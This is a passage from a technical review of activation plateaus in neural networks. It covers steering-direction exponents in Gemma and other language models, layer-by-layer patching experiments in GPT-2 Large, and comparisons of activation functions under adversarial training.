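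sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₀.

At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the mixture leaves the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions. At p = 2.4 it is 2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06, so the mixture has to go 6% further. If the pure directions leave at 20°, the mixture leaves at 21.2°. As p → ∞, the factor approaches √2 and the mixture's angle approaches 28.9°.

### The exponents in language models

For their main comparison, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They built 33 contrastive directions, of which 14 concern meaning or grammar (such as honesty, wealth and tense), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions whose cosine similarity was below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions orthogonal would distort them.

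They also tested candidate features from MELBO and from SAEs. MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, searches for directions that change a later layer as much as possible, without labelled prompts. The SAE directions were the 33 latents most active on a sample of ordinary text. The controls were isotropic random directions, averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The last column shows the formula above applied to each mean exponent.

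| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

Random differences are the most informative control. They are built the same way as contrastive directions and have realistic covariance, but the paired prompts don't share a concept. The exponent for random differences is close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't explain the result for contrastive directions. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since the interval for its exponent almost reaches 2.

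The exponent for SAE latents is consistent with the earlier finding that these latents are about as sensitive as random directions. The superellipse equation divides each projection by that direction's own threshold, so p depends only on whether mixtures are less sensitive than the pure directions they contain, not on how sensitive those directions are. The two studies also selected different latents.

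The wealth and gender directions give an exponent of 2.40, and mixing them has a sensible effect on the text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma a neutral sentence about meeting someone and steered it towards both poverty and femininity, and the model continued by describing a homeless woman.

The result for contrastive directions also holds in five other models, from the Aya, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also varied the layers, response metric, text source and token position, and tried straight paths. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. It also stayed above 2 when they halved or doubled the threshold. The default threshold is half the peak response along the less responsive direction, so doubling it raises it to the peak itself.

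A rotation test gradually tilted each contrastive direction towards a random one. The median exponent for 40 pairs fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. A high exponent is therefore tied to the contrastive directions themselves, not to their general surroundings.

One weakness is that the superellipse equation leaves out any interaction between the two directions. Suppose the response depends on x² + y² − 0.2xy, where x and y are the projections divided by their thresholds. This function is quadratic and gives neither direction a special role, but an even mixture has to go 5% further to leave the plateau than it would without the xy term, so a fit would give p ≈ 2.4. Mixing d₁ with −d₂ would reveal the error, because that mixture would leave the plateau early and give p ≈ 1.8, but the paper's mixing angle covers only positive combinations. For interactions to explain the whole result,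 though, they would have to reduce the response for most of the 318 pairs, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

### Why p = 2 can't favour every feature

When p = 2, the model becomes R = F(vᵀAv), where A = Σ_i w_i f_i f_iᵀ. The matrix A has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the residual stream has dimensions, which is too few to single out every feature when features are in superposition.

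If three equally weighted features lie in a plane with their lines 60° apart, the network can't suppress mixtures of them without suppressing the features too, because its response is the same in every direction. For example, a step of length 1 gives a response of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 along one feature and 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5 halfway between two features.

A value of p above 2 removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that every feature stands out. In this crowded plane, the features are more sensitive than the directions between them only when p is above 4. A smaller p is enough when features are closer to orthogonal, as they can be in thousands of dimensions.

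Unequal sensitivities are a further difficulty. Suppose three orthogonal features have weights 4, 4 and 1. At p = 2, an even mixture of the first two gives a sum of 4, while the third feature alone gives 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite this kind of case against p = 2, but the mixture still gives about 3.5 at p = 2.4. An exponent of 2.4 therefore favours each feature over its mixtures with equally sensitive features, but not over every other direction.

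### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied their method to the toy denoising network from *A tale of three theories*. The network receives a list of numbers, one per feature. Two features have the value 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added to all of them. The network should remove the noise, and it computes

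y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · Ex).

E is a fixed random matrix with entries of 0, 1 and −1, and c_in and c_out are two tuned numbers. There are 1,024 hidden units for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so features have to share units. The activation function tanh³, the cube of tanh, almost erases small inputs and levels off for large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.001, 1 into 0.44 and 3 into 0.99.

For pairs of true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features per hidden unit. It fell towards 2 as the directions became less similar to the true features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, the same range as for the contrastive directions. If contrastive directions are imperfect copies of the features a language model uses, the exponent for those features could be well above 2.4.

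This inference is tentative because the toy network has binary features and an activation function designed to suppress small inputs, while language models typically use functions such as GELU and SiLU. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values and treat the toy network mainly as a check of the method.

The toy network also shows that the model shouldn't be extended from pairs to many directions at once. With 8,192 features, single features left the plateau at a distance of about 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93. For the pair that the paper plots, p is 2.91, which predicts about 4.7 for the mixture, as observed. A random direction spreads over all 8,192 features, and the same formula predicts that it should leave at about 15, roughly 3.5 times the distance for a single feature. The observed distance was only about 1.4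 times as large.

### Why a high exponent doesn't identify a feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find unknown features by searching for directions with a high exponent p. In preliminary experiments, they found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 seems necessary for a direction to be a feature, but isn't sufficient.

*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a later experiment with J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 100 pairs of these directions for Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B and concluded that the model doesn't favour them over their mixtures. Because J-lens otherwise seems to work well, the result lowered their confidence in both J-lens and their own method.

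Even for contrastive directions, an exponent above 2 doesn't show why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, perhaps related to broad basins. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins along semantic steering directions, which would make those directions special even if the network weren't correcting interference. Plateaus could also arise because the layers return activations to a manifold of natural activations. The difference between contrastive directions and controls is compatible with all of these explanations, and is direct evidence only that the network responds more to some directions than to their mixtures.

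### Random directions overstate stability

Averaging over random directions makes an activation look more stable than it is along directions that carry meaning. In three language models, the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones. In the toy network, measuring along random directions overstated the tolerance for a single feature by about 40%.

The difference varies across activations. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, the response exceeded the random baseline for most of the 30 prompts at every angle, but at some angles this was only 63% of prompts. A median over prompts therefore doesn't show that some activations are about as stable along these directions as along random ones.

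Outputs may be stable in random directions partly for a reason unrelated to plateaus. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates from the Jacobian that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls into directions that have no effect on the output. If these figures refer to squared length, the part that does affect the output has 24% to 37% of the perturbation's length. According to the paper, that part shifts the scores of many tokens incoherently, while a steering vector shifts them consistently towards a trait. This would make the response to random perturbations weak even in a linear network, which has no boundaries.

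The difference matters for robustness because changes to real inputs aren't random. Translating a prompt from English into Mandarin moves its activation roughly along the contrastive direction between the two languages, where the plateau is comparatively narrow. Experimenters chose the contrastive directions for their meaning, so other directions may do more damage. A search that maximises the response, as MELBO does, comes closer to measuring worst-case robustness, but it can also miss the most damaging direction.

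## Experiments that locate the plateaus in the network's layers

A response curve can show that a plateau exists, but not which layer or layers between the perturbation and the measurement produced it. Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for these layers in *Activation plateaus* (October 2025), using GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks.

The researchers chose pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. For each pair, they recorded the two activations at the last token early in the model and moved from one to the other by spherical interpolation, changing the length evenly. They replaced the original activation with each interpolated one (a step called patching), ran the remaining blocks, and plotted the relative distance of the result. The curve was fairly straight for some pairs, but for others it stayed near 0, rose abruptly and levelled off near 1. They mostly analysed a pair with plateaus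 and used a pair without them for comparison.

### Varying the blocks between interpolation and recording

| Kept constant | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation at an early block | Block where they record the activation | Later recording gives flatter plateaus and a sharper boundary |
| Recording after the last block | Block where they interpolate | Earlier interpolation gives flatter plateaus and a sharper boundary |
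| Number of blocks in between | Position of those blocks in the model | Plateaus appear even late in the model, but earlier blocks sharpen them more |

Recording at a later layer adds late blocks to the path, so sharper plateaus could come from the larger number of blocks or from something special about the late ones. Moving the start and end of the path together, while keeping the number of blocks constant, separates the two effects. The number of blocks mattered most, and Shinkle and Heimersheim conclude that all blocks have a similar effect, with varying strength.

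The plateaus build up gradually across blocks rather than in any single one, much as a mildly nonlinear function becomes almost a step when applied 12 times. Later blocks have a weaker effect, possibly because the residual stream grows. A block that adds a vector of length 10 can turn a stream of length 50 by up to 11.5°, but a stream of length 200 by at most 2.9°.

### Freezing attention and MLP outputs

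Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the interpolation with either attention or the MLPs frozen in every block, to find out which matters for the plateaus. They froze a layer by replacing its output with the average of that output over all interpolation steps, so that it stayed constant along the path.

Freezing attention had little effect on the curves. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely.

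The residual stream explains why. If x(α) is the interpolated activation, a_l(α) the output of attention in block l and m_l(α) the output of the MLP, the final stream is

x(α) + Σ_l a_l(α) + Σ_l m_l(α).

With the MLPs frozen, the last sum is a constant. The stream still carries x(α) to the end, and only attention can bend the path. If attention's output varies little, the result is close to x(α) plus a constant, and the relative distance is close to a diagonal. A frozen layer can't flatten the curve near its ends, because that would require offsetting some of the change in x(α) or stretching the middle of the path much more than the ends.

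However, freezing a layer at its average output may fix it at a value it never produces. Suppose an MLP outputs −1 along some direction on one plateau and 1 on the other, with the boundary halfway between the two prompts. The average is 0, which matches neither prompt, so all later blocks receive an unusual activation. The plateaus might vanish partly because these blocks no longer work normally.

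Freezing the attention layers is a partial control for this, since their average outputs can also be unnatural and the plateaus survived. But if attention outputs vary little along the path, freezing them is a much milder intervention. A cleaner test would replace each MLP output with (1 − α)m_l(0) + α·m_l(1). Both ends of the path would then match ordinary runs of the model, and the MLP outputs would change at a steady rate between them. If the plateaus still disappeared, their cause would have to be the uneven change in the MLP outputs.

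Attention could also produce plateaus in principle. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, if the first token's score minus the second's is Δ, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). If Δ rises evenly from −8 to 8 along a path, this weight is 0.018 a quarter of the way along, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.982 at three quarters, so there is a plateau on each side of a boundary. If Δ only rises from −1 to 1, the weight goes from 0.27 to 0.73 in nearly a straight line. Shinkle produced a curve with plateaus in an artificial example by interpolating between two vectors that made a head attend to different tokens.

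The choice of prompts may have kept attention's role small in GPT-2 Large. Both prompts in a pair have the same earlier tokens, so the same information from them is available to the last position throughout the path. Attention might matter more if the last token determined which earlier word the model had to retrieve.

### Removing LayerNorm

Each GPT-2 block applies LayerNorm before the MLP, which rescales the activation to a standard size and then applies a trained scale and shift. LayerNorm could plausibly sharpen boundaries, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the residual stream becomes shorter near a boundary, and a step of fixed length turns a short vector further than a long one. For example, a step of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 50 by 1.1° and a vector of length 35 by 1.6°. The same step therefore produces a larger change after rescaling when it is taken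 near a boundary.

Baroni and colleagues made a variant of GPT-2 Large that replaces LayerNorm with a linear operation. Repeating the basic experiment in this variant gave almost identical curves, with slightly less sharp plateaus.

Baroni and colleagues made the variant by removing LayerNorm from a trained model, which disrupted it, and then fine-tuning the model to restore its performance. Other parts of the network may have taken over what LayerNorm did, and a model trained without it from the start might work differently. The experiment shows that a network can have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in ordinary GPT-2.

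### Jacobian norms and switching units at the boundary

If the MLPs create the plateaus, their sensitivity should change along the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the Jacobian of each MLP's output with respect to its input at every interpolation step and took its Frobenius norm. In the pair with plateaus, the norm peaked at the boundary, with a wide peak in early blocks and a narrow one in later blocks. They had expected this narrowing because the interpolated points start evenly spaced and each block pulls most of them towards the ends, so only a few remain near the boundary in later blocks.

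In the MLP's Jacobian, W_out D W_in, only the slopes in D change along the path, so they must cause the peak. In terms of these slopes,

‖J‖² = Σ_k Σ_l φ′(z_k) φ′(z_l) (w_k·w_l) (u_k·u_l),

where w_k and u_k are the ingoing and outgoing weights of hidden unit k. If the weights of different units are nearly orthogonal, this is roughly the sum of φ′(z_k)²‖w_k‖²‖u_k‖². At a boundary, either more units have large slopes or the units with large slopes have larger weights.

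The norm doesn't include the residual stream, which carries a perturbation past the MLP even when the MLP barely responds to it. So low MLP sensitivity alone doesn't make the network's response flat in absolute terms.

Stretching one part of a path can make the relative distance look flat elsewhere. Suppose a network leaves distances unchanged along most of a path of length 1 but stretches the middle tenth 50-fold. The output then travels 0.45 + 5 + 0.45 = 5.9, but covers only 0.45 of that, or about 8%, in the first 45% of the path. The plot shows two clear plateaus even though the network hasn't damped any perturbation. Giglemiani and colleagues' finding that the L2 response in GPT-2 small usually begins with a gentle slope fits a mixture of stretching at the boundary and some damping around the activation. Damping near real activations is more useful for robustness, and plotting absolute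 distances as well would show how much damping there is.

The Frobenius norm also measures sensitivity in every direction, although the path follows only one. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of each step instead.

They also counted the hidden units whose output switched between positive and non-positive from one step to the next. Longer steps cross more switching surfaces, so they divided this count by the distance the MLP's input had moved. In most blocks, the resulting density jumped moderately at the boundary. It showed no such jump elsewhere on the path or in the pair without plateaus.

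Switching is only approximate in GPT-2 because the slope of GELU changes gradually around 0. A unit whose input moves from −0.01 to 0.01 counts as having switched, although its slope only changes from 0.49 to 0.51. A unit whose input moves from −1 to −0.01 isn't counted, even though its slope changes from −0.08 to 0.49. The jump suggests that many units pass through the curved part of GELU at about the same place. Counting large slope changes could confirm this.

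Both peaks are correlations. The 36 blocks also don't provide independent evidence, because each block receives a path that earlier blocks have already bent. The experiments cover one model and a few selected pairs of prompts. They don't show how common plateaus are, or why the same MLPs produce a jump for one pair and a steady change for another. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in several other model families but not in Gemma, so repeating the freezing experiment in models with and without these curves would be useful.

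### Magnification near decision boundaries

Image classifiers offer a comparison in which the boundaries have a clear meaning, since a decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training makes a network stretch the input space near these boundaries.

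They measured how much the network enlarges a tiny volume around an input x on the way to a hidden layer. If J is the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the input, the factor is

√det(JᵀJ),

which equals the product of the singular values of J, the factors by which J stretches a set of orthogonal directions. Measuring this in a hidden layer makes the test more informative. At the output, magnification near the decision boundary is almost unavoidable in a classifier that works, because the output has to change from one class to another.

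Before training, we would not expect magnification to follow the classes. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, the magnification factor depends only on the length of x. They then trained small networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units to separate points on either side of a sine curve. By the end of training, the factor was largest near the curve's peaks, and in the widest network it followed the decision boundary closely.

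For two inputs and n hidden units, their formula shows where the magnification comes from:

det(JᵀJ) = (1/2n²) Σ_j Σ_k M_jk² φ′(z_j)² φ′(z_k)²,

with M_jk = w_j1 w_k2 − w_j2 w_k1. A pair of units contributes if their weights point in different directions and both units have steep slopes at x. The units in this experiment were sigmoidal, which means that they are steepest in the middle of their range and level off on both sides. To magnify the area near the decision boundary, training has to place the steep parts of many units there. The peak in the MLP Jacobian of GPT-2 Large depends on the slopes in a similar way.

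The pattern also appeared with real images. Along a straight line between a handwritten 7 and a 6, the factor was small near the two images and large in the middle. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-34, a deep residual network, which they trained with GELU to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 92% accuracy. The contrast between the boundary and the images increased with each of the network's four groups of layers, as it does with depth in GPT-2 Large. They saw no such expansion in planes through three correctly classified images of the same class, but they did see it near boundaries that the network had misplaced.

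A version with ReLU gave similar pictures, although the factor is then constant within each activation region. In training without labels, the pattern appeared with the method Barlow Twins but not clearly with SimCLR. The published version, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026), makes the same main claims under a new title.

Large differences in volume can come from modest differences in stretching. The ResNet-34 maps 3,072 input numbers to 512 hidden units, so the volume factor is a product of 512 singular values. If each singular value grows by 1%, the volume factor grows by 1.01⁵¹² ≈ 163 times. A peak of two orders of magnitude therefore doesn't mean that any perturbation grows a hundredfold.

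The paper leaves open whether this magnification helps. Magnification may make classes easier to tell apart, but it could also make a network too sensitive to small changes in its input, which would fit the known vulnerability of classifiers to attack. The results don't settle this, because a steep boundary can be near the data or far from it.

### Where activation regions gather

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, studied how activation regions move during training. To measure the number of switching surfaces around an input x, they chose 25 random orthogonal directions and took a point a short distance from x, usually 0.005, both ways along each. At each layer, they counted the hidden units whose input differed in sign among these 50 points.

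In many networks, this count first fell, then rose around the training data, and then fell again late in training. Exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed the surfaces that left the data during the final fall gathering near the decision boundary, where the network's slope was also highest.

The maps come from a method developed in *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) for networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. The method starts with a polygon in the input space and cuts it along the lines where units in the first layer switch. Within each piece the first layer is affine, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines, and the same cutting can be repeated layer by layer.

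The table shows the number of activation regions in four slices of equal area through a network trained on handwritten digits.

| Location | Regions in each of two slices |
|---|---|
| Near the decision boundary | 123,156 and 88,362 |
| Away from the decision boundary | 33,273 and 32,018 |

The density is about three times as high near the boundary, but the network had only four layers of 200 units, and Humayun and colleagues had multiplied its initial weights by eight to delay its learning.

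Humayun and colleagues connect the migration to robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial images began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and had almost caught up with accuracy on ordinary test images by 200,000 steps. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error. It can fail because a flat network gives it no useful gradient, even if a damaging change exists nearby. They also found that robustness increased against AutoAttack, a more varied set of attacks, which makes it less likely that the improvement was only due to missing gradients.

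In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, the switching surfaces always began to migrate before the late gain in robustness. This order suggests a connection, but many other things also change late in training. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input using the current batch of training examples, keeps switching surfaces close to the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added it, the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. This supports a connection, though batch normalisation changes more than the position of the surfaces. Most modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, which limits how far the finding extends.

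The number of regions around an input isn't a reliable score for a network. Training with altered copies of the images gave a VGG11 classifier more regions around test images at about the same accuracy, and *SplineCam* interprets this as a sign that the network generalises better. But the 2024 work associates fewer regions around the data with robustness. The number also depends on the architecture. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network had 318 regions in a slice, while a convolutional network with slightly fewer weights had 8,814. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) looks for a firmer link to robustness by comparing the density of regions with total variation, which measures how much the output changes over the input space.

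The result most similar to the one for GPT-2 Large comes from a small 12-layer GPT that Humayun and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. After 197 training steps, many of its GELU units changed sign close to the training points. After 372,759 steps, the sign changes were concentrated away from these points, especially in the deeper layers. The model had also become more robust to small adversarial changes in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. This makes it more plausible that switching jumps at GPT-2's plateau boundaries for the same reason that regions gather at decision boundaries.

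Nonaka plans to test whether plateaus need a residual stream. In the image experiments, fully connected networks without one still magnify the space near decision boundaries, and their activation regions still cluster there, so at least these two features of a boundary don't depend on residual connections.

Nearly all of these results come from lines or planes through a few data points. *SplineCam* reports that the statistics of activation regions vary little between randomly oriented planes through the same image, but this result doesn't extend to the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds decision boundaries close to natural images within high-dimensional subspaces, across architectures and datasets. A path between two images can therefore show a wide plateau on each side of a boundary at the midpoint, even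 though a boundary lies much closer in other directions.

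## Comparisons of networks with different activation functions

Within an MLP layer, a small perturbation reaches the output only through the slopes of the activation function, so changing the function could widen or narrow a network's plateaus. No study appears to have tested this by measuring both plateaus and robustness in networks that differ only in their activation function. Nonaka plans to vary the task, the size of the network and whether it has residual connections, but not the activation function. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have found plateaus in language models that differ in many ways, and have compared the robustness of image classifiers without measuring plateaus.

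### Activation functions in language models with plateaus

GPT-2 has ordinary MLPs with GELU. Many newer language models have gated MLPs, in which each hidden value is a product,

h = φ(g)·u,

where g and u are two different linear projections of the layer's input. As Krause (2026), in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)*, notes, Llama and Mistral models use SiLU for φ, a combination called SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GELU. Qwen 3 also uses SwiGLU. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in models from all four families, so plateaus occur with both GELU and SiLU, and both with and without gates. Janiak and colleagues didn't see the usual jumps in Gemma, but GELU alone can't explain this exception, because GPT-2 also uses GELU and has clear plateaus.

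Comparing the widths of these plateaus wouldn't isolate the effect of the activation function. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and differs in depth, training data and the way it normalises activations. Any of these differences could change the plateaus.

The gates themselves could also matter more than the choice between GELU and SiLU. If w and v are the weights that produce g and u, a small perturbation δ changes the hidden value by

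φ′(g)·u·(w·δ) + φ(g)·(v·δ).

With a SiLU gate at g = −5, φ is −0.033 and φ′ is −0.027, so the unit blocks nearly all of the perturbation unless u is large. At g = 2 and u = 3, the unit multiplies w·δ by 3.3 and v·δ by 1.8. Without gates, the slope of a hidden unit is at most about 1.1 for SiLU or 1.13 for GELU.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Krause trained versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with different activation functions. The model with GELU reached a perplexity of 73.76, and the model with Krause's own function, GEM, reached 72.57. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. These models would be good candidates for a plateau experiment because they are similar in size and quality, but Krause compared their performance and did not test how they respond to perturbed activations.

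An experiment comparing plateaus across activation functions would have to keep the architecture, the data and the number of training steps the same, and train each version from several random starting points. It should tune the learning rate separately for each function, since a rate that works well for ReLU may work badly for another. The resulting networks should have similar accuracy on unperturbed data.

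Superposition could complicate comparisons between activation functions. *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, a forum post, compares more than 20 activation functions in small toy networks. Tanh eliminated superposition, GELU and SiLU reduced it, and similar functions such as CELU and GELU produced very different amounts of it at almost the same loss. If plateaus come from error correction for superposition, changing the activation function could alter the plateaus by changing how many features share a layer, even if the function's slopes had no direct effect. Experimenters would therefore need to measure superposition too.

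They would also need to measure both random and worst-case robustness, ideally by perturbing the same layer where they measure the plateaus.

### Adversarial training with an adjustable activation function

The most systematic comparison of robustness comes from Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Its aim is to find weights that minimise

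average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label of image x and L is the loss. At each training step, an attack searches for a damaging δ, and the weights then change to reduce the loss on x + δ. Yu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, so no pixel value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

They adjusted the activation function with a single number, α. The simplest version is a scaled softplus,

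φ(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)).

Differentiating this function and multiplying by x gives x·σ(αx), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Repeating both steps gives a third version. The second derivative φ″ has a maximum of α/4 for the first version, α/2 for the second and α for the third.

The slope of each version goes from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right. Since φ″ is the rate at which the slope changes, the area under it is always 1. A higher maximum therefore means the same change happens over a narrower range. For x·σ(αx), φ″ is positive where |x| is below about 2.4/α. The width of this range is 4.8 for SiLU, but only 0.34 when α = 14 and the maximum is 7.

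Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole-number α from 1 to 50 and tested it with AutoAttack. At the same α, the three versions differed considerably in accuracy under attack, but their curves of accuracy against the maximum of φ″ nearly coincided up to a maximum of about 15. Accuracy under attack was highest for maxima between 4 and 10. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern for x·σ(αx) with a wider network and two other adversarial training methods, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained only one network per setting.

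Their explanation for the decline below 4 is that low curvature leaves the network too close to linear, which limits what it can learn. This can't be literally true of the set of functions that the network can represent. All three versions satisfy

φ_α(z) = φ_1(αz)/α,

so a network with α = 14 computes exactly the same function as one with α = 1 whose weights and offsets going into each hidden unit are 14 times as large and whose outgoing weights are 14 times as small. What α changes is training. With ordinary starting weights and a small α, most units begin on the gradual part of their curve, and training may not make the weights large enough to reach the sharper part. Yu and colleagues did find that accuracy on unaltered images also fell at low curvature, which fits an effect on training as well as it fits their own explanation.

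### Testing the curvature claim on standard functions

Yu and colleagues also compared their activation functions with standard ones, using the same training method and attack. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Function | Maximum of φ″ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Lost to the attack (points) |
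|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 | 35.28 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 | 34.45 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63 | 48.75 | 33.88 |
| Leaky ReLU | infinite | 84.52 | 51.24 | 33.28 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 | 33.86 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88 | 51.69 | 33.19 |
| x·σ(14x) | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 | 32.45 |

ReLU and GELU are at opposite ends of the curvature scale but only 0.32 points apart in robust accuracy. This is consistent with robust accuracy peaking at a curvature between 4 and 10, because two functions on opposite sides of a peak can perform equally well. It also shows that having less curvature than ReLU isn't an advantage in itself.

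SiLU, GELU and ReLU also belong, at least approximately, to the family x·σ(αx), with α equal to 1, about 1.7 and infinity respectively. In order of increasing α, the robust accuracies are 48.08% for SiLU, 51.69% for GELU, 54.79% for α = 14 and 51.37% for ReLU, which fits the claimed peak well.

ELU doesn't fit this pattern. Its maximum φ″ is higher than GELU's, but its robust accuracy is 8.58 points lower. ELU also has a different shape, since it equals x for positive x and e^x − 1 for negative x, and so levels off at −1 instead of 0 as x decreases. The maximum of φ″ may therefore predict robustness only among functions with similar shapes.

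Yu and colleagues list the maximum curvature for Mish as 0.362, which appears to be a mistake. Mish is x·t(x), with t(x) = tanh(ln(1 + e^x)), so its second derivative at 0 is 2t′(0) = 2 × (1 − 0.6²) × 0.5 = 0.64. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also ranks Mish above SiLU, whose maximum curvature is 0.5. The correction supports the curvature claim, because it places Mish between SiLU and GELU in curvature, which is also its place in robust accuracy.

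The difference between ReLU and GELU, 32 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with one training run per function, is too small to matter. When Krause trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from three random starting points, clean accuracy with these two functions typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs. The 3.1-point advantage of x·σ(14x) over GELU is harder to attribute to chance. Some of it may come from selection, because Yu and colleagues tried many values of α but trained each standard function only once. If 50 settings were equally good and runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best result would be about 0.7 points above the average.

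### Why less curvature doesn't mean a flatter network

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier paper on curvature, studies explanations that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It derives a bound on the second derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. Activation functions with smaller first and second derivatives lower this bound, so the explanation changes less when the image changes slightly.

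An explanation can be stable even when the output is not. The function f(x) = 100x has the same slope everywhere, so its second derivative is zero, but a step of 0.1 changes the output by 10. On a plateau with a sharp boundary, the output is stable but the slope changes quickly at the edge. If the slope rises from 0 to 10 over a distance of 0.5, the second derivative must be at least 20 somewhere in that interval. Low curvature throughout a network would therefore rule out sharp boundaries, although it could still allow the output to respond gently to changes in the input.

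*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* concerns the gap between performance on training images and on test images. It does not necessarily conflict with the range recommended by Yu and colleagues, even though all the smooth functions it considers have maxima of 2 or less, because lower curvature could reduce both overfitting and robust accuracy. For example, a network with 60% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 10 points, while a network with 48% and 46% has a gap of only 2 points but is less robust on new images.

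Predictions based only on the derivatives of the activation function have also been unreliable. *Stable and Robust Deep Learning By Hyperbolic Tangent Exponential Linear Unit (TeLU)* (2024) argues that functions with bounded, smoothly changing derivatives should be more robust, and therefore ranks its own function, TeLU, first, followed by GELU, ELU and Mish. But Yu and colleagues found that Mish was 5.64 points more robust than ELU, and the best function in their table, x·σ(14x), changes slope much faster than GELU.

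Training can easily undo a small difference between activation functions. GELU's largest slope is 13% higher than ReLU's, so with the same weights, the worst-case amplification over 17 layers could be 1.13¹⁷ ≈ 8 times as large. But if training makes each layer's weights 12% smaller, this difference almost disappears. Comparing the activation functions is therefore not enough to predict which trained network will respond less to a perturbation.

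### Eleven functions under a one-step attack

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared ReLU with ten other functions: RReLU, softplus, GELU, SELU, CELU, SiLU, HardSiLU, HardTanh, TeLU and Mish. They put each function into the same modified ResNet-18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent. They tested each function with three kinds of altered training images and two learning-rate schedules, which gave 66 results.

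Dang and colleagues recommend ReLU overall because most other functions beat it in either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it in both. For particular settings, they prefer ReLU when the learning rate is fixed, suggest TeLU when the rate falls during training, and recommend CELU when the training attacks are strong. At its default setting, CELU is identical to ELU, the weakest function in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The ranking therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers train and test the networks.

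Other choices in the same study had large effects on robust accuracy, even without a new activation function:

| Change | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on images from projected gradient descent instead of a one-step attack | 27.27 | 47.05 |
| Add noisy images to the training data | 47.05 | 65.41 |
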